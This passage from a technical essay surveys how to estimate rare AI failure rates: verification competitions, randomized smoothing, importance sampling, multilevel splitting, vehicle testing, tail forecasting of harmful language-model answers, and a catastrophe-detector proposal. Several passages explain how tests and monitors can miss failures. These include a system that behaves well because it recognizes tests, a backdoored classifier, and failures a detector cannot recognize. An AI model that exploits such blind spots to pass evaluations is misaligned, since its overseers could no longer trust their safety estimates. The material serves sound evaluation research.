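The annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition runs such tools on shared problems with a time limit. It had 8 teams and 25 sets of problems in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and 13 tools and 30 sets in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The table lists some of the 2026 problems.

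| Network | Parameters | What the verifier tries to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier for sentences put to a chatbot | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence's paraphrases gets the right class |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | The advice meets a safety rule for all aircraft positions and speeds in a region |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | No change of up to 1/255 per color value alters the label |
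| Image classifiers for 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | No small change to the image alters the label |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | No small change to selected pixels, from one pixel to all of them, alters the label |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track within the time limits, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. These results are impressive for problems that are exponentially hard in principle, but the networks are small. The largest has less than a twentieth of the parameters of the smallest Qwen2.5 model that Kotte studied. The designers of the vision transformer problems made those networks unusually shallow and narrow so that verifiers might be able to handle them, and the networks label only about 60% of ordinary images correctly.

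How much a proof covers depends on S. Worst-case guarantees are realistic for systems with few inputs or state variables. The collision-avoidance networks have only five inputs, so a proof can cover a whole region of flight situations. In another set of problems, the proof must cover every state of a simple control system with two to six state variables.

A proof of this kind covers only one image and those close to it. A set of problems proposed by Konstantin Kaulen uses networks trained to be easy to verify. One network labels 83.5% of test images correctly, but the verifier could certify only 66.0% against changes of up to 2/255. A similar network labels 57.2% correctly, and the verifier could certify 35.5% against changes of up to 8/255. These percentages are averages over a test set, so like any other average, they don't determine the result for the next image. Across six such networks,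 the verifier also failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 problems after 1,000 seconds each.

The sentence problems most resemble the assistant's case, and they show how hard it is to describe language formally. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The developers generate paraphrases of a sentence and draw the smallest box that contains all the paraphrases' lists. The proof covers every point in the box, including many that may not correspond to any sentence, but a paraphrase they didn't generate can fall outside it. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers.

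Verifiers are also software and can have bugs. The organizers counted 94 results from the fourth-place tool that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and one from the winner. Nobody knows the right answer to most problems in advance, so a false proof is detected only if another tool finds a counterexample. Some problem sets therefore contain deliberately hidden failures, and Ladner and colleagues would eventually like every tool to output a proof that others can check.

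### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives worst-case guarantees for much larger networks, because it uses only their outputs. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter analyzed it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The system classifies many copies of an image, each with random noise added, and returns the most common label. The noise on each color value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

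Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, A. If p_A is above one half, then the smoothed system returns A for every image within distance

$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

of the original. Φ⁻¹(p_A) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p_A of a bell curve lies, and distance is the square root of the summed squared changes in color values.

The proof considers the worst case among all classifiers that give the label A with probability p_A, which is the one whose probability of A falls most when the image is shifted. This classifier divides the space of images with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Moving the image a distance r toward the boundary lowers the probability of A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. This probability stays above one half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Any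 other classifier with the same p_A gives A at least as high a probability after the same shift.

Nobody knows p_A exactly for a large network, so the tester has to estimate it. Suppose she classifies 100,000 noisy copies of an image and all of them get the label A. The chance of a different label could still be as high as about ln(1/δ)/n, the same bound as after the assistant's clean test. With δ = 0.001, the value Cohen and colleagues used, this is 6.9 in 100,000. The certified distance is then 3.81σ, even if the network would give the same label to every possible noisy copy. A million copies would raise it to 4.35σ and 10 million to 4.83σ.

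The 1-in-n limit matters little here because the tester only needs to show that other labels would stay in the minority after a shift, not that they never occur. She also chose the noise and knows its distribution exactly, so the distribution can't differ between testing and use. A sample of this noise can therefore support a statement about every image within a certain distance, whereas a sample of user requests can't.

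Each certificate has a chance δ of being wrong, so if she certifies 100,000 images at δ = 0.001, up to 100 certificates could be wrong on average. To keep the chance of even one wrong certificate to 5%, she can lower δ to one in 2 million, which reduces the largest certifiable distance only from 3.81σ to 3.62σ.

The larger limitation is that each certificate covers only a small region. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues could give both a correct label and a certificate for a distance of 0.5 for 49% of test images. An image has about 150,000 color values, each between 0 and 1, so a change of that size spread evenly over the image would alter each value by about a third of one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Each new image in service also needs its own certificate, which takes another 100,000 runs of the network.

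### Is verification impossible in general?

One set of problems in the competition shows why no verifier can be fast on every network unless P = NP. Edoardo Manino built these networks from logical formulas. Each formula combines clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some way of setting the variables to true or false makes every clause true. This problem, called 3-SAT, is NP-complete, and computer scientists generally believe that no algorithm solves all cases quickly.

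To turn a formula into a network, we can represent true as 1 and false as 0. A unit that computes ReLU(c − a − b) then outputs 1 if the clause above is false and 0 if it is true. Other units detect inputs between 0 and 1, so the specification can exclude them. Proving that no input satisfies all the clauses is the same as proving that the formula has no solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network would solve 3-SAT quickly.

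In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) goes much further and claims that several mathematical results make safe, highly capable AI impossible. Some of these results follow from the stated assumptions. Yao proves that checking whether a system is perfectly safe is coNP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem where one counterexample is enough to refute the claim. The proof uses a construction similar to Manino's, in which the system acts safely when a formula is true and unsafely when it is false, so it is perfectly safe only if the formula is always true.

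Yao extends this to systems that may fail on a small share of inputs, but the proof works only if that share is below 2^−m, where m is the number of input bits. For an input of 100 bits, about twelve characters of text, that is less than one in 10^30. Yao then treats verifying a failure rate below one in a billion, a plausible requirement for dangerous systems, as equally intractable, which the theorem doesn't support. By the rule of three, about 3 billion random tests without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a billion. That is a lot of testing, but the number of tests doesn't grow with the length of the inputs.

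The hardness result also concerns the worst system a verifier could be given. Yao defends this focus by arguing that capable AI systems will seek out the inputs on which they fail. That is a reason to care about the worst input, but it doesn't make every system hard to verify. A developer can choose a system that is easier to verify, as the designers of Kaulen's networks tried to do.

Two of Yao's statistical claims agree with the arithmetic of clean tests. The first is that learning from random experience to avoid a disaster of probability p takes more than about 1/p examples. The second is that for any finite set of tests, some system passes them all and fails elsewhere. The first claim doesn't apply if the developer can construct examples of disasters herself, as in learning with catastrophes.

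Yao's central geometric claim, that the safe settings of a network's parameters have zero volume and so training will almost certainly never find one, is wrong as stated. If a network is safe with some margin to spare, any small enough change to its parameters leaves it safe, so the safe settings around it fill a positive volume. Take a network that outputs ReLU(wx + b) for inputs between 0 and 1, and call outputs of 1 or more unsafe. Every setting with w and b between 0 and 0.4 gives outputs of at most 0.8, so this whole square of settings is safe.

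Yao's own experiment also contradicts the claim. Of 50,000 randomly chosen simple systems, 186 (0.372%) had a failure probability below the 1% limit. If the set of systems meeting that limit had zero volume, the sample would have contained none. The theorem meant to extend the result to every nonzero error limit treats the systems that meet a looser limit as a subset of those that meet a stricter one, when the reverse is true.

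A separate argument that training paths miss the safe set is valid only because it assumes the set is extremely thin. That assumption can hold if safety means satisfying many exact equations at once, but if safety means keeping harm below a limit, the set can have volume, as in the square of settings above.

Yao also claims that no list of alignment techniques can make every system safe. If refusing to act counts as safe, a technique that replaces any system with one that always refuses is a counterexample. Yao avoids this in another theorem by requiring techniques to preserve a system's capability. In the proof of that theorem, Yao hides a catastrophic behavior behind a secret code and concludes that finding it takes exponential effort. But the behavior occurs on about half of all inputs, so ten random tests of the original system would miss it only about one time in a thousand. A behavior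 that occurred on a single secret input would be far harder to find.

Yao's estimate of the rarity of safe systems also depends on how safety is defined. For systems that answer yes or no to 10-bit inputs, Yao counts 2^1,024 possible patterns of behavior and calls exactly one safe. If safety instead meant never answering yes to one particular input, half the patterns would be safe.

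## Can testing be aimed at the rare failures?

Verifiers can't yet handle large networks, and random tests usually miss rare failures. Rare-event estimation is a compromise that dates back at least to 1951, when physicists used it to calculate how particles pass through shielding. A tester picks inputs on which the system is likely to fail, then corrects for that selection when estimating the failure probability p. This often takes far fewer tests than counting failures in a random sample.

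### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester draws inputs from a distribution q that favors failures. Let P(x) be the probability of input x in normal use, and let c(x) be 1 if the system fails on x and 0 otherwise. Her estimate from n tests is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,c(x_i), \qquad x_i \sim q$$

The ratio P(x)/q(x) is the weight of the test. If q makes an input 1,000 times as common as it is in normal use, a failure on that input counts as a thousandth of a failure. On average, the estimate is correct:

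$$\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}\,c(x) = \sum_x P(x)\,c(x) = p$$

This holds for any q that gives some probability to every input on which the system can fail. If q(x) is zero for a failing input, that input drops out of the first sum and the estimate is too low.

Suppose the assistant fails on one request in a million, and the tester has a good idea of what those requests look like. She draws her test requests so that 10% of them come from the failing set, in their natural proportions. Each failure has a weight of one in a million divided by one in ten, or 0.00001. In 1,000 tests she sees about 100 failures, and her estimate is 100 × 0.00001 / 1,000, or one in a million. The number of failures typically varies by 9 or 10 between batches of 1,000 tests, so the estimate is usually within about 10% of the truth. If she drew requests at random, she would need about 110 million of them for the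 same precision.

The whole gain comes from knowing where the failures are. The ideal q would draw only failing inputs, in their natural proportions. Every weight would then equal p, and a single test would give the exact answer. But the tester can't use this distribution, because its formula contains the failure probability they are trying to find, as *Metamodel-based importance sampling for the simulation of rare events* (2011) points out.

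### Learning from weaker agents

In their 2018 work on agent evaluation, Uesato and colleagues built a useful q without knowing the failures in advance. They used small agents from an earlier generation of AI. One type drove a simulated race car and failed if it hit a wall. The other was the standing humanoid mentioned earlier, which failed if it fell.

The researchers trained a second network to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions (the shape of the track or the initial pose) and from how far the agent's training had progressed. They used records from the agents' training, when failures were more common.

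The search for a failure drew 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated these steps until the agent failed. Predicting risk takes almost no computation compared with simulating an episode.

Uesato and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the failure rate. They drew starting conditions at random and kept each one with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk. For example, they would keep a starting condition with a predicted risk of 1 in 10,000 one time in a hundred. They ran the agent only on the starting conditions they kept, and weighted the failures to correct for this selection. They prove that the square root gives the most precise estimate if the predictions are correct. Only the relative risks matter, so the estimate doesn't change if the predictor overstates every risk by the same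 factor.

The table shows the number of episodes each method needed. The figures for finding a failure are medians over five agents.

| Task | Random testing | With the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Find one driving failure | 1,000 | 5 |
| Find one humanoid failure | 110,000 | 33 |
| Estimate the driving failure rate within a factor of 3, with 95% confidence | 11,000 | 750 |
| Estimate the humanoid failure rate within a factor of 3, with 95% confidence | 510,000 | 15,000 |

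In the median case, finding a failure took 198 times fewer episodes for driving and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. In computing time, including the time to train the predictor, the gains were 27-fold and 61-fold. Estimating the failure rate took only about 15 and 34 times fewer episodes. A search can stop at the first failure, whereas an estimate has to include every kind of failure in the right proportion.

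The researchers also tried replaying the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. For one of the humanoid agents, this found no failures because the agent had learned to handle all of those cases, although it still failed on others.

Another experiment compared 50 versions of a humanoid agent, saved at regular intervals during training, to find the most reliable one. By the end of the comparison, random testing had found no failures in 36 of the 50, so it gave no basis for choosing among those 36. Testing guided by the predictor found a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing could be expected to find. The last version was not the best, because reliability did not improve steadily during training.

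These gains all depend on the assumption that the finished agent fails in much the same way as its weaker versions. Uesato and colleagues could check their estimates because the failures were still fairly common. They measured the true rates with 5 million random driving episodes and 20 million random humanoid episodes. If an agent failed once in a billion episodes, this check would be impractical, and the tester would have to rely on the assumption without checking it.

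### Multilevel splitting

Weaker versions are unnecessary if the tester has a score that shows how close each input came to causing a failure. Let s(x) be such a score, with a failure whenever s(x) is at least 0. Multilevel splitting sets a series of rising levels, L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = 0, and writes the small probability of failure as a product of larger ones:

$$P(s \ge 0) = P(s \ge L_1)\times P(s \ge L_2 \mid s \ge L_1)\times \cdots \times P(s \ge L_K \mid s \ge L_{K-1})$$

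For example, a probability of one in a million is the product of six probabilities of 0.1. The tester draws 10,000 random inputs and sets L₁ so that the 1,000 highest scores are above it. She keeps those 1,000 inputs, discards the rest, and makes copies until she has 10,000 again. She then changes each copy in many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes the score below L₁, so that the copies spread out over the inputs with scores above L₁. She sets L₂ so that a tenth of the new scores are above it, and repeats the process for the remaining levels. If about a tenth of the inputs pass each of the six levels, the estimate is about one in a million.

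If the copies were independent at every level, 60,000 inputs would give an estimate with a typical error of about 7%. A random test of that size would have a 94% chance of finding no failure.

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues applied splitting to neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018). They first tested it on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already checked 500 required properties of this network and found that 172 could be violated. Splitting found a violating input for each of the 172, while 10 billion random samples missed the 8 rarest. A typical run of splitting took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for random sampling.

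They then tested image classifiers, the largest with about 2 million parameters. They changed every pixel of an image by a random amount up to some limit and estimated how often the network's label changed. The score was the network's output for the strongest wrong label minus its output for the right one. The two methods agreed closely where failures were common enough for random sampling to measure.

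Most of the computation goes into the small steps. Webb and colleagues used up to 1,000 steps per input at each level in their first experiment. With those settings, estimating a probability of one in a million takes about 50 million runs of the network, about a quarter of what random sampling would need for the same precision. The advantage grows quickly for rarer failures. Estimating a probability of one in a trillion takes twice as many levels and about 110 million runs, while random sampling would need more than 90 trillion.

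Splitting can therefore produce extremely small estimates. In one experiment on handwritten digits, Webb and colleagues followed the probability down to e^−250, or about 1 in 10^108, before treating it as zero. No random test could check such a figure, which relies on the assumption that the score rises on the way to every important failure. That assumption can fail if someone has tampered with the classifier so that it mislabels any image containing a particular pattern of pixels. If the score stays low until the whole pattern is present, the method will keep moving toward ordinary near misses and probably never find the pattern.

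### Accelerated tests of automated vehicles

These methods suit automated vehicles because developers can simulate traffic and control how the other drivers behave. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained simulated background drivers to challenge the car under test. They removed uneventful moments from the training data so that the drivers learned only from dangerous ones. The method made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster in tests of a real automated vehicle on highway and urban test tracks with simulated traffic.

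Several of the same researchers have since proposed a safety test based on this approach for independent testers to use. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), most simulated drivers behave naturally. At dangerous moments, the program picks the driver who poses the greatest threat and makes that driver more likely to attempt risky maneuvers.

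The weight of a simulated trip is the product of the weights of all the maneuvers in it. If a driver naturally cuts in once in 10,000 opportunities and the program raises this to once in ten, a crash after the cut-in counts as a thousandth of a crash. If the trip contains two such maneuvers, the crash counts as a millionth.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, used the test on Autoware, an open-source driving system. From about 3,500 simulated trips, they estimated a rate of 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers. They also found a bug that left the car stuck in a roundabout, which the developers then fixed. These results show that the procedure works in practice, but they are a weak test of its power to find rare failures, because ordinary simulation would also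 soon expose a system that crashes every 330 miles or so.

The weights correct for the difference between the altered traffic and the natural simulated traffic, but not for differences between the simulation and real traffic. The researchers adjusted the simulated drivers' errors to match real crash records, and the natural simulated traffic had 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to the real figure of 3.00. But they gave Autoware the exact positions of other road users instead of having it detect them, so the test could not show a crash caused by failing to detect a pedestrian.

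The choice of dangerous moments also assumes that the tested car will have trouble in the same situations as a human driver. The program doesn't know how the car will react, so it uses a model of human driving to predict which maneuvers might cause a crash. Situations predicted to be harmless occur only as often as in natural traffic. If the car fails in a situation that any human would handle easily, the test finds that failure no faster than random simulation. This could matter a great deal, because a study cited by Liu and colleagues found that more than 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behavior beforehand.

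Their framework also includes a test of basic skills, in which Autoware passed 6 of 14. One was reacting to a car that cuts in, and Autoware avoided a collision in all 36 test cases. The test is designed to give 95% confidence, but only if a car that passes one case will also pass similar ones. In the cut-in example, the researchers set the chance of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero. Without such an assumption, 36 randomly drawn cases with no collision would only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 8%.

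### Failures that the search overlooks

Aiming tests can't help much unless the tester knows or assumes something about where the failures are. Suppose all possible requests to the assistant are divided into a million groups, each with a millionth of the traffic. If the tester runs 100,000 tests, each group gets an average of 0.1 tests. However she chooses them, at least one group has at most a 10% chance of being tested. A system that fails only on that group's requests will pass all her tests at least 90% of the time. It would pass 100,000 tests drawn at random from the traffic 90.5% of the time, so aiming hardly improves the chance of catching it.

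The two-system argument implies that choosing each test based on earlier results doesn't help, because the tester can't use those results to find a failing group she hasn't tested yet.

Overlooking a group of failures is a more serious problem because the estimate may show no sign of it. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves this using a single input that follows a bell curve, with a failure region at each end.

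We can picture the input as a crosswind that pushes a car out of its lane. Gusts are measured in standard deviations, with those from the left positive and those from the right negative. The car fails if a gust is above 5, which has a probability of 0.29 in a million, or below −4.5, which has a probability of 3.4 in a million. The failure probability p is therefore about 3.7 in a million.

Suppose the tester knows only about the danger from the left. She draws 10,000 test gusts from a bell curve centered on 5, and the car fails in about half of the tests. After weighting the failures, she estimates the probability of failure at about 0.29 in a million, with a 95% margin of error of about 5% of that estimate. The true probability is thirteen times as high. Her results show no sign of the error because none of the tests comes anywhere near −4.5, which is 9.5 standard deviations from the center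 of her curve. More tests of the same kind would narrow the margin of error without correcting the estimate.

Her q gives every gust some probability, so the estimate is still correct on average over all possible series of tests. About one series in 10^17 would include a gust below −4.5, and that failure would have so much weight that the estimated "probability" would exceed 100 billion. These huge estimates offset the low ones in the average, but in practice no tester will ever see one.

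Arief and colleagues warn that multilevel splitting and other general-purpose methods carry a similar risk. *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (2024) notes a separate problem with importance sampling, which is that the estimate may not settle on an accurate value when the number of tests is strictly limited.

Uesato and colleagues argue that their estimates covered all the important failures, because any badly undersampled kind of failure would have had enormous weights and made the estimates vary widely. This isn't conclusive, because the variation appears only if the tests reach the undersampled failures, as the crosswind example shows. The estimates' agreement with millions of random episodes is much better evidence. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that if the predictor underrates some failures, a limited number of tests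 will often give an estimate that is too low. They expect this to be less of a problem in their case because a predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overstate the risk.

A tester can keep every weight at or below 2 by drawing half of her tests at random from normal traffic. An overlooked failure then can't have the enormous weight it had in the crosswind example. But the random half finds unexpected failures no faster than any other random tests. If she runs 100,000 tests and the 50,000 random ones reveal no new kind of failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 6 in 100,000 on the rate of unknown failures, or 600 a day for the assistant. She may know the rate of the failures she aimed at to within a few percent, but her bound on the others is twice what it would have been if all 100,000 tests had been random.

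Arief and colleagues propose a way to get a valid upper bound from aimed tests. They assume that if one set of conditions causes a failure, any conditions at least as extreme in every respect do too. So if the car stays in its lane in a given wind and rain, it is also safe in anything milder. The tester counts all conditions as failures unless a successful test shows that they are safe, and uses importance sampling to estimate the total probability of those counted as failures. If she had never tested gusts from the right, she would have to count them all as failures, so the gap in her testing would give her an upper bound that is too high, at least 50%, rather than an estimate that is too low.

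The assumption is reasonable for wind, rain and braking distances. It is hard to apply to an assistant because written requests have no natural order from mild to extreme. A safe answer to one request therefore doesn't prove the assistant will answer any other request safely.

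## Can a failure rate be estimated before any failure is seen?

Importance sampling and splitting depend on a search that eventually reaches some failures. If it reaches none, the tester can still measure how close the assistant came to failing on each test request and extrapolate from the closest cases, or use the network's weights to calculate how often it would fail.

### Measuring how close each request came

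A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A request's elicitation probability is the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows the behavior the tester is worried about.

Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, use this number in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) to forecast failures that a test was too small to reveal. A tester who samples one answer to each of 1,000 requests learns only whether each answer was a failure, and she may see none. If she instead measures the elicitation probability of each request, she can see which requests came closest to a failure.

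Counting harmful answers is a poor way to measure small elicitation probabilities. By the rule of three, after 100 harmless answers to the same request, its elicitation probability could still be as high as 3%. For one particular sentence, a tester can instead multiply the probabilities that the model gives to the sentence's successive tokens. This takes a single run of the model, even if the result is one in a trillion. But a dangerous answer can be worded in many ways, and this calculation covers only one of them.

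### Extending the line

Extreme-value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It shows that under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, after converting each elicitation probability p into a score ψ = −ln(−ln p). The score rises with p and can take any value, so extrapolating it never gives a probability above 1. With a Gumbel tail, the logarithm of the share of requests that score above s is close to a straight line when s is high:

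$$\ln P(\psi > s) \approx a s + b$$

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The highest score among N deployment requests should be near the level that one request in N exceeds. Setting the probability to 1/N and solving for s gives

$$s_N = -\frac{\ln N + b}{a}$$

The slope a is negative, so the forecast rises with N. Every tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies ln p by the same factor.

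Suppose the tester measures 1,000 requests to the assistant. The highest elicitation probability is one in a million and the tenth highest is one in 100 million. Going from the tenth highest to the highest therefore changes the power of ten from −8 to −6, which multiplies it by 3/4. The table continues this pattern.

| Level that one request exceeds in every | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
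| 100 | 1 in 100 million | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 | forecast |
| 1 million | 1 in 340 | forecast |
| 10 million | 1 in 79 | forecast |

The riskiest of a day's 10 million requests would then have about a 1.3% chance of getting a catastrophic answer. The forecast probabilities for all the requests add up to about 0.3 expected catastrophic answers a day, or a 26% chance of at least one. Almost three-quarters of that expected number comes from requests ranked between 10th and 10,000th by risk, none of which is very dangerous by itself. Jones and colleagues also found in their data that the overall risk could be high even though no single request had a high elicitation probability.

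If the tester had sampled only one answer to each of the 1,000 requests and found no catastrophic answers, her upper bound would have been 30,000 a day. The forecast is 100,000 times lower, and most of that difference comes from assuming that the line stays straight.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful to write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured how likely two Claude models and their base versions were to give a specific harmful answer to each request. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they then forecast the highest such probability among another 10,000 to 90,000 requests.

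When they used 900 requests to forecast 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value, compared with 72% over all the sample sizes they tried. They also fitted a bell curve to all the scores in each sample, which amounts to a log-normal distribution for −ln p. The log-normal forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel-tail forecasts, probably because most of the scores in a sample come from ordinary requests and provide little information about the extremes.

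Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a system look safer than it is. A forecast that is too low 34% of the time can't serve as a 95% upper bound.

The table shows the average error in orders of magnitude, where 1 means a factor of 10 and 2 a factor of 100.

| Forecast | Gumbel tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability (all sample sizes) | 1.7 | 2.4 |
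| Share of requests above a chosen elicitation probability (from 1,000 requests) | 0.76 | 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer (from 1,000 requests) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The average of 1.7 in the top row is surprisingly high if 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of 10. For both figures to hold, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

In a smaller experiment closer to ordinary use, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. In 75% of cases, their forecasts correctly predicted whether any request would have an elicitation probability above 50%. Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving option in multiple-choice questions under different standing instructions from developers.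 When no instruction in the sample had made the model favor such an option, the forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.14 on average, only slightly better than the log-normal fit's 0.18.

### What the forecast assumes

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment requests come from the same distribution, and they do not study users who adapt their requests to the model. They acknowledge that a sample may be too small to show how the extreme tail behaves, and that a line fitted to only ten points depends heavily on which requests were sampled. They tested forecasts for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the sample. They expect the method to extend to billions of requests, but they lacked the resources to check.

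The most serious risk is that deployment contains a rare kind of request that the test missed. Suppose one request in a million belongs to a kind with an elicitation probability of 50%. A test of 1,000 requests has a 99.9% chance of containing none of that kind, so the tester fits the same line and still forecasts 0.3 catastrophic answers a day, when the true figure is about 5.3. The two-system argument applies here too, because measuring elicitation probabilities gives her more information about the requests she tested but none about the kind she missed.

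In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found large underestimates on real data. They took chatbot users' messages that a dataset marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

They trace the errors to three causes. The highest scores in a sample vary by chance, which tends to make a forecast from ten points slightly too high. The tail may also curve instead of following a straight line, which can make the forecast too high or too low. Finally, the sample may lack a rare, risky kind of input, which makes the forecast too low.

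Schwarzer and Niekum point out that a better forecasting formula won't help if a model's scores on common inputs contain little information about its scores on rare ones, so they change the model instead. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small part that stands in for the test and a large part that stands in for deployment. They fit the line to the small part, measure how far the highest scores in the large part are from it, and adjust the model to reduce that error. Training could also make the forecasts accurate by making the model more dangerous on common inputs, so they allow only adjustments that would lower an input's risk score.

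In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, this training reduced the squared forecast error on new inputs by a factor of about 60. Training the model directly to lower its risk, or correcting the forecast afterward, reduced the squared error by less than a factor of 6. For an agent that had to avoid rare traps in a simulated grid, this training reduced it by a factor of 14, similar to ordinary training for better performance. On the toxic messages, a gentler version of the training reduced it by a factor of 3.3 in the median case.

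The training also lowered the worst risks about as much as direct risk reduction did, so improving predictability this way doesn't seem to reduce safety. But the training error is measured only on inputs in the developer's large set. If that set contains no requests of a certain kind, the training can't directly correct the forecast for them, and the developer has to hope that the improvement carries over to them.

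### Estimating without finding a bad input

The other approach starts from the network's weights. A red team (a group that tries to make a system fail) may search for a long time without finding a catastrophic input, even though its methods have a tiny chance of producing one. The Alignment Research Center proposes estimating that chance from the structure of the network, without finding such an input. It hopes this would also expose a system that behaves well only because it recognizes most tests, since such a system would probably make an occasional mistake.

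Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold at once, each of which holds for one input in a million. If the structure of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}$$

The tester can measure the three separate probabilities with a few million samples, whereas observing a catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸.

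The estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. Suppose that in one of every 1,000 cases where the first condition holds, the other two hold as well. The probability of a catastrophe is then one in a billion, which is a billion times the estimate, and 3 million samples would have only a 0.3% chance of containing an example. Because the samples are too few to confirm independence, the tester has to derive it from the network itself.

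In a large network, the relevant structure may be far too complicated for a person to understand. The Alignment Research Center wants an algorithm to use that structure, working from a formal explanation that could be as long as the network. It conjectures that every network has an explanation of roughly that length, from which an algorithm can estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling in the same computing time. It expects such an algorithm to do much better than sampling on trained networks, because they have a lot of structure.

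### The catastrophe detector

The Alignment Research Center would count an output as a failure if a catastrophe detector, which is also a neural network, flags it. Connecting the detector to the assistant creates one larger network that outputs 0 or 1, and the task is to estimate how often it outputs 1.

The detector could be a weaker AI system that people trust. To compensate for its weakness, the developer could give it more time than the assistant, let it question the assistant about each part of a proposal, and let it run its own experiments. The detector could also flag anything it did not understand.

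The estimate can be useful even if the detector misses most catastrophes. If the detector recognizes only one in 1,000, the calculated probability is 1,000 times too low, but it is above zero and may still be higher than for a safe system. It is a much bigger problem if the detector can never recognize a certain kind of catastrophe, because a capable system could learn to produce only that kind. False alarms also limit the test, since a detector that wrongly flags one harmless output in a million can't be used to distinguish a safe system from one that causes a catastrophe once in a billion outputs.

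### Why exact answers are out of reach

Even with a perfect detector, nobody expects to calculate the exact probability for every network. The Alignment Research Center explains why with a 3-CNF, the kind of logical formula that Manino turned into networks for the verification competition. Its example has five variables:

$$(x_1 \vee \neg x_3 \vee x_4) \wedge (\neg x_2 \vee x_3 \vee \neg x_5) \wedge (x_2 \vee \neg x_4 \vee x_5)$$

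The symbol ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". Suppose a system acts catastrophically whenever its input makes the whole formula true. The formula is true for 20 of the 32 ways to set the variables, so the failure probability is 62.5%.

With 300 variables there are about 10⁹⁰ settings, so listing them all is impossible. As with the verification problems, computer scientists believe that no fast method works for every formula, even if it only has to approximate the number of settings that make the formula true.

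A rough estimate is still easy. Each clause with three different variables is false for one of the eight ways to set them, so it is true with probability 7/8. If the clauses were independent, a formula with C clauses would be true with probability (7/8)^C. That gives 67% for the example, fairly close to 62.5%, and 1.6 in a million for 100 clauses.

More information about the formula can improve the estimate. Suppose one variable appears in 20 of the 100 clauses, never with a "not". Setting it to true satisfies those 20 and leaves 80. This happens half the time, so the estimate rises to about 11 in a million.

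For formulas chosen at random, the average probability is exactly (7/8)^C. That estimate can be badly wrong for a formula that someone selected because many settings satisfy it, and training selects a network's weights in a similar way. The Alignment Research Center therefore hopes to build the estimate alongside training, updating it with the same information that shapes the network.

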